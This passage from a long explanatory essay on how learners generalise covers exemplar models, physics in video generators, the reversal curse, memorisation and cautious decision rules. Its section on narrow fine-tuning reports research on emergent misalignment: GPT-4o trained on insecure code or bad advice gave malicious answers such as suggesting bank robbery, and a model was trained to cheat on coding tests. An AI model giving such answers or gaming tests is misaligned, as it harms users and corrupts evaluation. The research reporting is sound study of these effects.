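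The generalised context model predicts such reversals. Count leftward speeds as negative, measure distance by the difference in speed, and let the sensitivity *c* be 1. For a ball moving right at speed *u*, a stored video at speed *v* is at distance *v* − *u*, and its mirror image is at distance *v* + *u*. The chance of copying a leftward video is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2u}}$$

which is 12 per cent at a speed of 1 but less than 1 per cent at 2.5. A learner with the law of inertia would never reverse the ball.

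### Which features the models matched first

To find out what counts as "nearest", Kang and colleagues tested pairs of features against each other. For instance, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the first frames of a video showing a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour but changed the shape immediately after those frames, turning red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. Colour therefore took priority over shape. Tests of the other pairs ranked the features, from highest priority to lowest, as colour, size, speed and shape.

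This design is the same as the cue-conflict condition in the dax experiments, so it can't show whether the learner relies on examples. A model that had learned the compact rule "red things are balls" would also turn a red square into a ball. The speed experiments are better evidence of copying.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes with four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. They tested their largest model on ten unseen combinations, and people judged whether its videos broke the laws of physics. After training on 6 combinations, 67 per cent of the videos looked wrong. This fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60. Each combination added 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity increased together, but quantity alone had done little to improve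 predictions for the rolling balls.

### Asking for a different gravity

Kang's models were trained only on simple simulations. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested the nearest-case account on three existing video generators: LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter. They gave each generator a first frame and a text prompt describing the physics, for example gravity as on the Moon or on Jupiter. They then tracked the object and calculated which value its motion actually followed.

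They compared two explanations for failures on unusual values. If a generator falls back on a single default, such as Earth's gravity, the value it produces is

$$\hat{\theta} = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

where θ is the requested value, θ<sub>0</sub> is the default, and α is how far the generator follows the request. If it copies the nearest familiar case, it should follow the request within the familiar range and stick at the edge of that range beyond it.

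Eight of the 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity produced enough usable motion to judge, and neither explanation fitted any of them. In several, the result depended mainly on the random seed, the number that sets the noise from which a generator starts. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1. The statistical evidence for this dependence on the seed was clear in five of the eight cases.

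Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed that their method recovers the right values from real simulator videos. But they could not measure any motion in many of the generated videos, including every video for 10 of the 18 combinations. Newer versions of the generators also exist.

The results rule out copying the case nearest to the requested value, because a generator doing that would at least follow ordinary requests. The generators could still be copying in another way. If the part of the prompt about gravity doesn't affect a generator's output, the seed could determine which familiar kind of fall it reproduces. Kang's models were given frames that showed the speed, so the two studies tested different things. Khanbayov and Kurban also gave one generator, DynamiCrafter, frames that showed the motion, but its objects then hardly fell at all.

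### A lamp in an earthquake

The strongest evidence against nearest-case copying comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's swing. The training rewarded only accurate video and included no equations of motion.

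In one test, the earthquake changed halfway through a video, for instance by stopping, so the lamp's motion no longer matched any training record. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately. Four of the others followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest, SANA, followed 27.

A subtler test concerned how long each swing takes. For small swings, a pendulum's period hardly depends on how far it swings. For larger ones, the period is

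$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the largest angle in radians and *T*<sub>n</sub> is the period for very small swings. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, mostly in the 1 per cent of two-second clips with swings beyond 45 degrees.

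After seeing two seconds of a true swing, five of the six models predicted longer periods for large swings. This effect shrank only a little when Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose period did not depend on its size, so the models weren't simply continuing the rhythm they had seen.

But when the models received a single frame of a lamp held at 45 or 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the effect, and only with three of four random seeds. Hunyuan, the second most accurate model overall, left the lamp motionless in mid-air in all 40 of its tests at 60 degrees, although it had swung the lamp correctly from that angle when given two seconds of motion to start from.

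Li and colleagues explain this by separating a law from the state it acts on. A model needs the lamp's position and speed to predict a swing. Two seconds of video show both, but one frame shows only the position, so the model has to treat the lamp as starting from rest. In the training videos, a lamp at rest always hung almost straight down. Nearly all releases from 10 or 20 degrees, which are closer to that position, produced a swing. A model can therefore follow a law on unseen cases and still depend on familiar examples to infer where the motion starts.

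The researchers tested directly for copying by varying the length of the lamp's suspension. Training covered effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the tests used 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the nearest case would swing these lamps at the pace of the shortest or longest lamp in its training data. Wan, Hunyuan and Helios instead swung the shorter lamp faster and the longer lamp slower than any in training, every time. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away.

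These tests went less far beyond the training range than some of Kang's, so they were easier. Pretraining also seems to matter. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models on the same lamp videos without a pretrained video generator. These models fitted ordinary cases about twice as accurately as Wan and lengthened the period correctly after two seconds of motion. But they went beyond the training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When a scene contained three lamps, they merged them into one in the middle, where the training videos had always put the lamp. Kang's models had also learned motion from a narrow set of simulations, so their copying may reflect that training more than a limit of video models in general.

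## Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data

Li and colleagues trained video models on lamps with a narrow range of lengths, and the best models could then show longer and shorter lamps swinging correctly. Fine-tuning language models on narrow datasets has had less predictable results. Some models could repeat a new fact but couldn't answer a question that reversed it. Others learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

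### Ranking chess players

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland gave people and language models the same new facts to learn. They ranked Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by an invented ability at chess. Learners saw eight true-or-false statements about the four pairs of neighbours in the ranking, such as "X is better than Y", with the names in each pair always in the same order. The test had 40 statements covering all ten pairs in both orders, so learners had to reverse what they had learned and chain facts together.

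Seventy-two people saw each statement 20 times and found out after each answer whether they were right. The researchers analysed the 54 who got at least 80 per cent right in the last four rounds. They also fine-tuned three models of about 70 billion parameters (DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) until every run got all eight statements right.

On the test, people got 90 per cent right when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86 per cent when he ranked below. The fine-tuned models got 79 and 73 per cent. These averages include the eight learned statements. On the other 32, the models' scores work out at about 73 and 66 per cent. The models did no better than chance on plain reversals. They did better at comparing the top player with the bottom one, but a learner can do that by associating one name with "better" and the other with "worse".

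Most people seem to have built something more compact, a single ranking that covers all 40 statements. Thirty-seven of the 54 reported having the whole ranking in mind during the test. Those who relied on a ranking scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered chained questions faster. Llama 3.1 also got nearly everything right when Han and McClelland put the ranking in its prompt as a single line. The model could use a ranking, but fine-tuning on the separate statements had not produced one.

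The comparison favours people somewhat. It leaves out the quarter of participants who didn't learn the statements. People could also think about the ranking between questions, while fine-tuning gave the models no chance to reason about what they were learning.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already named failures like these in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked it for the description given the name, or the name given the description.

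| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data included each fact in 30 different wordings. It also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences are reversible. Neither helped, nor did a much larger dataset. When given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

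Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and web pages probably mention most celebrities far more often than their parents.

Part of the cause is that next-word prediction rewards a model for producing the description after the name, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama scored 0 per cent on one reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversals by training them on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

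### The same facts in the prompt

Models can reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt. On Berglund's celebrity dataset, the model got nearly all the reversals right when the data was in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning.

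The fine-tuned model made mistakes because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever description the question gave. It had generalised by learning which names tend to appear in that position, and this overgeneralisation hid whatever it knew about the individual people.

The gap was smaller on other material. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, so that "gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Prompting still did better on reversals and on syllogisms. When the training text gave only a category's parent and the test asked what followed from it, both methods did badly.

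Chan and colleagues' small transformers followed the rule only when they learned in the weights, so learning in the weights doesn't always generalise more narrowly than learning in context.

Lampinen and colleagues also got fine-tuned models to generalise more widely by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training text, then adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than prompting. The additions contained no new facts, but they meant that the model was trained directly on the inferences. The researchers tested only one model, which is now old, and the made-up words they used may have made prompting look worse than it is.

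### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

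Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and added controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in one of eight subjects, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

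Models trained on secure code or correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned, so the effect depends on the flaws in the answers, not on fine-tuning itself. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary one. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers without showing it any.

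The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a harmful request. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model can still refuse harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

Later datasets produced stronger effects than insecure code. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, and that 99 per cent of the model's answers were coherent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8 per cent (medical), 34.5 per cent (financial) and 27.3 per cent (sports) of questions outside those subjects.

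Rates of misaligned answers are hard to compare across papers, partly because researchers calculate them differently. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misaligned answers as a share of all answers, while other papers report them as a share of coherent answers only. If half of a model's answers were incoherent, the second method would double the rate.

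"Broad" also needs qualification. By my count, 27 of Wang's 44 questions concern health, dangerous activities, unethical advice or vulnerable users. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice doesn't have to generalise far to answer these badly. Insecure code is less similar to these questions, and training on it had a weaker effect, as one would expect if misalignment weakens with distance from the training data. But Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the data and to the code models' habit of answering with code, so this comparison can't establish that distance is the cause.

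### Goblins

Harmless habits also spread beyond the context in which a model learns them. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins for no obvious reason. The cause was a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this reward gave higher scores to answers mentioning such creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit also appeared outside it.

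The figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* suggest that goblin mentions had a fairly limited spread beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality at first. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. Yet GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. The company had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

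### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or about everything. Under the size principle, thousands of purely medical examples should strongly favour the narrower generalisation.

Standard fine-tuning removes that evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, for instance, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained their models to predict only the answers, not the questions. Each training answer is then equally probable under both hypotheses. All the questions are medical, but the absence of questions about cooking doesn't count against the broader hypothesis, because the model isn't trained to predict the questions. Which hypothesis it learns therefore depends on its inductive bias.

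Fine-tuning may favour whichever solution is easiest to reach by changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a generally misaligned solution is easier to reach, and more stable, than one confined to the training subject. In their own experiments, models that fitted the training data better usually became more misaligned. They also varied the learning rate in several ways to find a run that fitted the data equally well without the broad misalignment, but saw no meaningful improvement. They tried this with only one model and dataset, so a narrow solution may still exist.

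The general solution may be easy because the model already represents the traits involved. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

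On this account, GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pretraining. The fine-tuning only trains it to give bad car advice, but strengthening one of these characters to make that advice more probable also makes the character's other traits more probable.

The researchers selected these features for their effect on misalignment, so the steering results are a less independent test than they seem. Other models provide better support. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent by steering these features. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

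However, models learning to act like villains can't explain every case. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser degree. Any further training may wear away some of a model's earlier safety training, but this can't be the full explanation either, because Wang and colleagues found just as strong an effect in a model that had no safety training.

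### Narrowing and widening the effect

Mixing good data into the training set reduces misalignment. With the size of the dataset fixed, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once a quarter of the health advice was bad, or three quarters of the code was insecure. They also largely reversed the misalignment from insecure code with 35 training steps on secure code, using four examples per step. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, so the correction generalised across subjects as readily as the misalignment had.

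Common ways of restraining a model during training do less. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave it in that subject and in others. The two rates roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of subjects, but were often similar across models. Weight decay and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how the weights can change, hardly altered the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less in the first place.

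Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α is −0.5 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 62 per cent of the time with the steeper slope and 49 per cent with the shallower one. The order reverses when the model gives unsafe medical advice less than 50 per cent of the time, so the shallower slope reduces unsafe do-it-yourself advice only once the model has learned the medical behaviour well.

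The same method didn't work for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Models were about as sycophantic in new subjects as in the one they were trained on, whichever layers the researchers trained.

The system prompt used in training matters as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two small models four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. They defined narrowness as how often the habit appeared under the training prompt minus how often it appeared under others. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default state:

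$$d(s, s_0) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\right]$$

Here μ<sub>ℓ</sub>(*s*) is the model's average internal activity at layer ℓ under prompt *s*, *s*<sub>0</sub> is the default prompt, and *L* is a set of layers. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract mistakenly has narrowness increasing with similarity.)

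Changing the distance affected how far the trained behaviour spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1, so the model cheated about as much under other prompts as under the one used in training. Distance isn't the only cause, because aligning two unrelated prompts with each other left the distance almost unchanged, yet narrowness for sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9.

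To limit where a habit appeared, researchers penalised the model for changing its responses under the default prompt. After ordinary training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others. With the penalty, the figures were 61.0 and 4.5 per cent. The penalty supplies examples of where the habit shouldn't apply, which the original data lacked.

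These experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial systems. The goblin case shows that habits spread in large systems too, but it doesn't show that the same remedies would work there.

### Which cases are close?

Models fine-tuned on requests for computer code changed their answers to questions about boredom, a very different subject. Models fine-tuned on a sentence naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time" couldn't answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", even though that question is about as close to the sentence as possible. If "close" means similar in subject or meaning, the models generalised too far in the first case and not far enough in the second.

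Two examples may be closer together or further apart in the model's own representation than they seem to a person. If insecure code and malicious advice both activate a toxic persona, an exemplar model that gives the most weight to that feature will treat them as similar. A name followed by a description may share few features with the same description followed by a blank. Both results would then be conservative, in the sense that the model generalises only to examples with similar features, although neither looks conservative to a person.

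This explanation is too easy to fit to the results if researchers work out the distances only after seeing them. As Pothos conceded, similarity can explain anything unless something limits which features count. To test the explanation fairly, researchers have to measure the distances before fine-tuning and then predict how far the behaviour will spread.

Zhao and colleagues did this for system prompts, and Zhang and colleagues came close for questions. The model's internal activity on a question before narrow training predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in how harmless its answer would be after fine-tuning. But they had to fit that prediction to scores from fine-tuned models, so it shows that the representation contains relevant information, not that a distance chosen in advance would work. They also found that the more a test question's representation overlapped with those of the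 training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

Much of the variation remains unexplained. Zhao and colleagues recommend using their distance measure only to judge which training prompts will produce narrower habits than others, not how far a particular habit will spread.

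## Arguments for staying close to the examples by default

GPT-4o gave malicious answers after training on insecure code, which looks like an argument for caution, since a model that had applied the lesson only to code would have done less harm. Researchers have offered several arguments for caution as a default, but these support different policies: remembering odd cases, judging new cases by their neighbours, and refusing to act on unfamiliar ones. Evidence for one policy may not support another.

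### Cases that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that learners often need to memorise examples that look useless. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species in different settings. A few of these combinations are common and a great many are rare, so even a large dataset contains only one example of many of them.

Suppose a training set contains only one example of some kind, and its label can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Memorising the label helps if that kind makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, where *n* is the number of training examples, because more of the kind will probably turn up later. If the kind is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A learner that has seen one example of each kind can't tell which is the rarer one.

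A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1). Weighting every kind by this probability gives the average frequency of the kinds that a learner sees once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Feldman proves that any learning method *A* then satisfies

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[m_A]$$

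where err(*A*) is its expected error rate on new cases, opt is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve, and *m*<sub>A</sub> is the number of these single examples that it fails to fit.

For example, a population might have 50 common kinds that each make up 1 per cent of all cases and 5,000 rare kinds that each make up 0.01 per cent. In a training set of 100 examples, an average of about 68 will be the only one of their kind. About 18.5 of these will come from different common kinds, and those kinds together make up about 18.5 per cent of future cases. The other 49.5 will come from rare kinds that together make up only about 0.5 per cent.

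Here τ<sub>1</sub> is about 0.0028. If there are two labels and the learner guesses on all 68 examples, it gets 34 wrong. Its accuracy on new cases then drops by 34 × 0.0028, or 9.5 percentage points, from 66 to 57 per cent. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 18.5 useful examples, but the learner can't distinguish them from the others, so it has to memorise all 68.

The loss depends on some kinds having a frequency near 1/*n*. If five kinds that each make up 10 per cent of cases replace the 50 more common ones, about half of the examples are still one-offs, but the loss from ignoring them is only a quarter of a percentage point.

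Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with each kind's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit these single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the label from the rest of the data. A particular sum of two nine-digit numbers may appear only once in a training set, but a learner that can add fits it without memorising it. The long tail is therefore a reason to memorise exceptions, but not to avoid a rule that works.

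This argument also assumes that an example's label is probably right. Suppose a rule holds for 95 per cent of kinds, there are two labels, and a learner meets a single example that breaks the rule. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, the probability that the example is a real exception is 0.84, and the learner should memorise it. If 10 per cent are wrong, the probability falls to 0.32, and the learner should keep to the rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that memorising can hurt when labels are noisy, and says it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind extend to more typical datasets.

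### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on collections of photographs. They scored how far a network memorises training example *i* as

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

They defined the influence of a training example on a test example in the same way, using accuracy on the test example. They trained thousands of networks on random 70 per cent samples and compared those whose sample included a given picture with those whose sample didn't, because retraining a network without each picture in turn would have taken millions of runs.

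On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised pictures were therefore slightly more useful than average.

The results for individual pairs of pictures are more persuasive. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Most of those test pictures depended on a single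 training picture, as the theory predicts.

Some of this benefit is an accident of how people compiled the collections. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were weaker, and most of these linked visually similar pictures from different sets.

Memorising a picture usually had no detectable benefit of this kind. About 18,100 training pictures in CIFAR-100 had a memorisation score above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them appear in the pairs. The theory allows for this, because a learner has to memorise useless examples along with useful ones. Many rare kinds of picture will also be missing from a test set of 10,000.

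Further evidence comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can affect the result. Feldman cites a comparison in which these methods lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. Feldman and Zhang expect limits on memorisation to reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups, whose members are more often the only example of their kind.

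### Sampling the world densely

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial neural networks learn from so many examples, covering so much of the world, that they can interpolate between them without learning the rules that produced them. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of those surroundings.

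In one demonstration, a network with about 180,600 weights learned from 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range about as well as the true formula would, but failed on points beyond it, out to −15 and 15. In a second version, the curve followed the sine wave only in the middle and wandered arbitrarily on either side. With training points from the whole range, the same network fitted the new curve throughout. A learner that had seen only the middle and inferred a sine wave would have been wrong about the rest.

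Hasson and colleagues' main practical example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which can also tell apart people it has never seen. They expect the network would do badly on East Asian faces if it were trained without them. They also think psychologists underestimate how much data people get, since a child hears several million words a year.

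This account fits GPT-2 better than it fits the video models. GPT-2 could fill only small gaps in the addition table, while the video models generated videos of swinging lamps longer and shorter than any in training.

### Ten features with ten values

Dense sampling becomes impossible when many features can combine freely. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and seeing them all at one per second would take 317 years. Even 200 million different examples would cover only 2 per cent of them.

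A learner doesn't need to have seen the exact case, however, if a similar one will do. Each case has 90 neighbours that differ from it in one feature. With 200 million examples drawn at random, about 84 per cent of new cases would match a stored example or differ from one in a single feature, compared with fewer than 1 per cent with a million examples. With 20 features, even 200 million examples would almost never include one that differed from a new case in only one or two.

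A close neighbour is also little use if the one feature that differs determines the answer. A rule can avoid both problems. If each feature adds its own amount to the answer, a learner that knows this needs only 91 well-chosen cases to work out the answer for all ten billion: a starting case and nine variations of each feature.

Hasson and colleagues argue that real features don't vary freely. FaceNet takes in 145,200 numbers per image but reduces them to 128, in a space where pictures of the same person lie close together. It can then interpolate between faces in that space. But to build the space, the network had to learn to discard differences in lighting and angle, and ignoring irrelevant features is much of what distinguishes following a rule from judging by overall similarity. Direct fit may therefore work so well because the network has already done some abstraction.

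Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) suggest in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising rare examples can also help a learner handle new combinations of their features.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Another argument for caution rests on the subset principle's assumption that a learner who guesses too narrowly will be corrected, but one who guesses too broadly may never be. How much caution this justifies also depends on how much harm each error does.

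Let *p* be the probability that a broad rule is right. If the rule is wrong, each use costs *c*, and the learner makes *T*<sub>c</sub> such errors before finding out. If the rule is right but the learner holds back, each missed chance costs *b*, and the learner misses *T*<sub>b</sub> of them before finding out. Holding back is better when

$$(1-p)\,c\,T_c > p\,b\,T_b$$

If over-broad and over-narrow errors are equally harmful while they last, a learner that is 90 per cent sure of the rule should still wait to apply it when the over-broad error would last more than nine times as long. Unlike the size principle, this argument can justify narrow behaviour even when the broad rule is more probable.

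This argument works only if the learner gets evidence without having to test the broader rule. Children hear other people talk whether or not they try a pattern themselves. But someone who avoids all German Shepherds after a bite won't discover that most of them are friendly. Nothing corrects the over-narrow error in this case, so the same formula favours trying the broader rule, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

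### Declining to answer

Engineers build this caution into classifiers by letting them abstain, for example by passing a case to a person. The basic calculation goes back to C. K. Chow's work on recognising printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *r* for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.1, that threshold is 90 per cent.

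A classifier's confidence may be meaningless far from its training data, even if the classifier is an exemplar model. Suppose the generalised context model has stored one example of category A at position 0 and one of category B at position 2, with *c* and γ both equal to 1. It gives A a probability of 0.88 both at position 0 and at position −50, because the probability depends only on the input's relative similarity to the two categories, not on how similar it is to either.

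To abstain sensibly, the model needs a second test, such as whether the total similarity to all stored examples exceeds some minimum. That total is 1.14 at position 0 and almost zero at −50. So relying on stored examples doesn't by itself make a learner cautious.

The drawback of abstaining is that someone else has to deal with the cases. In the world of ten features, a learner with a million random examples would decline more than 99 per cent of new cases if it answered only when a stored case differed in at most one feature. If it allowed two differences, it would answer about 31 per cent. A learner would also abstain most often on rare kinds of case, for which it has the fewest examples.

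### Learning from a fixed record

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring reward, usually by trying them. When trial and error is too dangerous or expensive, the system has to learn from a fixed record of what others did, such as the treatments doctors gave and how patients fared. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

The system estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect from then on if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. For actions that rarely or never appear in the record, the estimate is an extrapolation and may be far too high or too low. Choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select the largest overestimate. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

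A system that learns from a fixed record can't try the action, which would soon reveal the error. The error also spreads to earlier actions, because the system calculates their values using the estimated value of the best next action.

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, deliberately lowers the estimates for actions outside the record. To the usual measure of prediction error, it adds the penalty

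$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where both averages run over the record and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is large when any action in a situation has a high value, so reducing it pushes high values down. The second pushes the values of recorded actions back up. An action that looks good but doesn't appear in the record therefore loses most.

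A simpler version of the same idea shows the drawback. Suppose 100 patients received treatment A, with an average benefit of 5, and four received treatment B, with an average benefit of 6. If the benefit to individual patients has a standard deviation of 2, the standard errors of the averages are 0.2 for A and 1 for B. Subtracting two standard errors gives cautious estimates of 4.6 for A and 4 for B, so the system recommends A. If B really is better by 1, future patients lose that much benefit on average. The system also gets no new data on B to correct the mistake unless someone else prescribes it.

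How well a system performs with conservative methods thus depends on the quality of its record. These methods can still improve on the record by combining the best parts of different cases, but they tend to miss good actions that hardly anyone tried. In these methods, "close" means similar to the recorded actions, so a different action doesn't count as close even if it has similar effects.

### Keeping the examples for later

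Storing examples also makes it easier to correct a wrong generalisation. Suppose a learner sees green diamonds called "dax" and purple circles called "fep", and decides that colour determines the name. If shape turns out to determine it instead, a learner that remembers the objects can sort them again by shape, while one that remembers only "green things are daxes" needs new examples. In the generalised context model, sorting by shape instead of colour takes only a change in the attention weights.

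Storage is seldom a serious objection for a computer. A case with ten features, each with ten possible values, takes about 33 bits, so a million cases fit in roughly 4 megabytes. Speed matters more, because comparing a new case with all of them one by one takes ten million feature comparisons, while the colour rule takes one. Indexing can greatly reduce that number, but finding close matches gets harder as the number of features grows. People may also never store the detail, as Schuler and colleagues objected to Ambridge.

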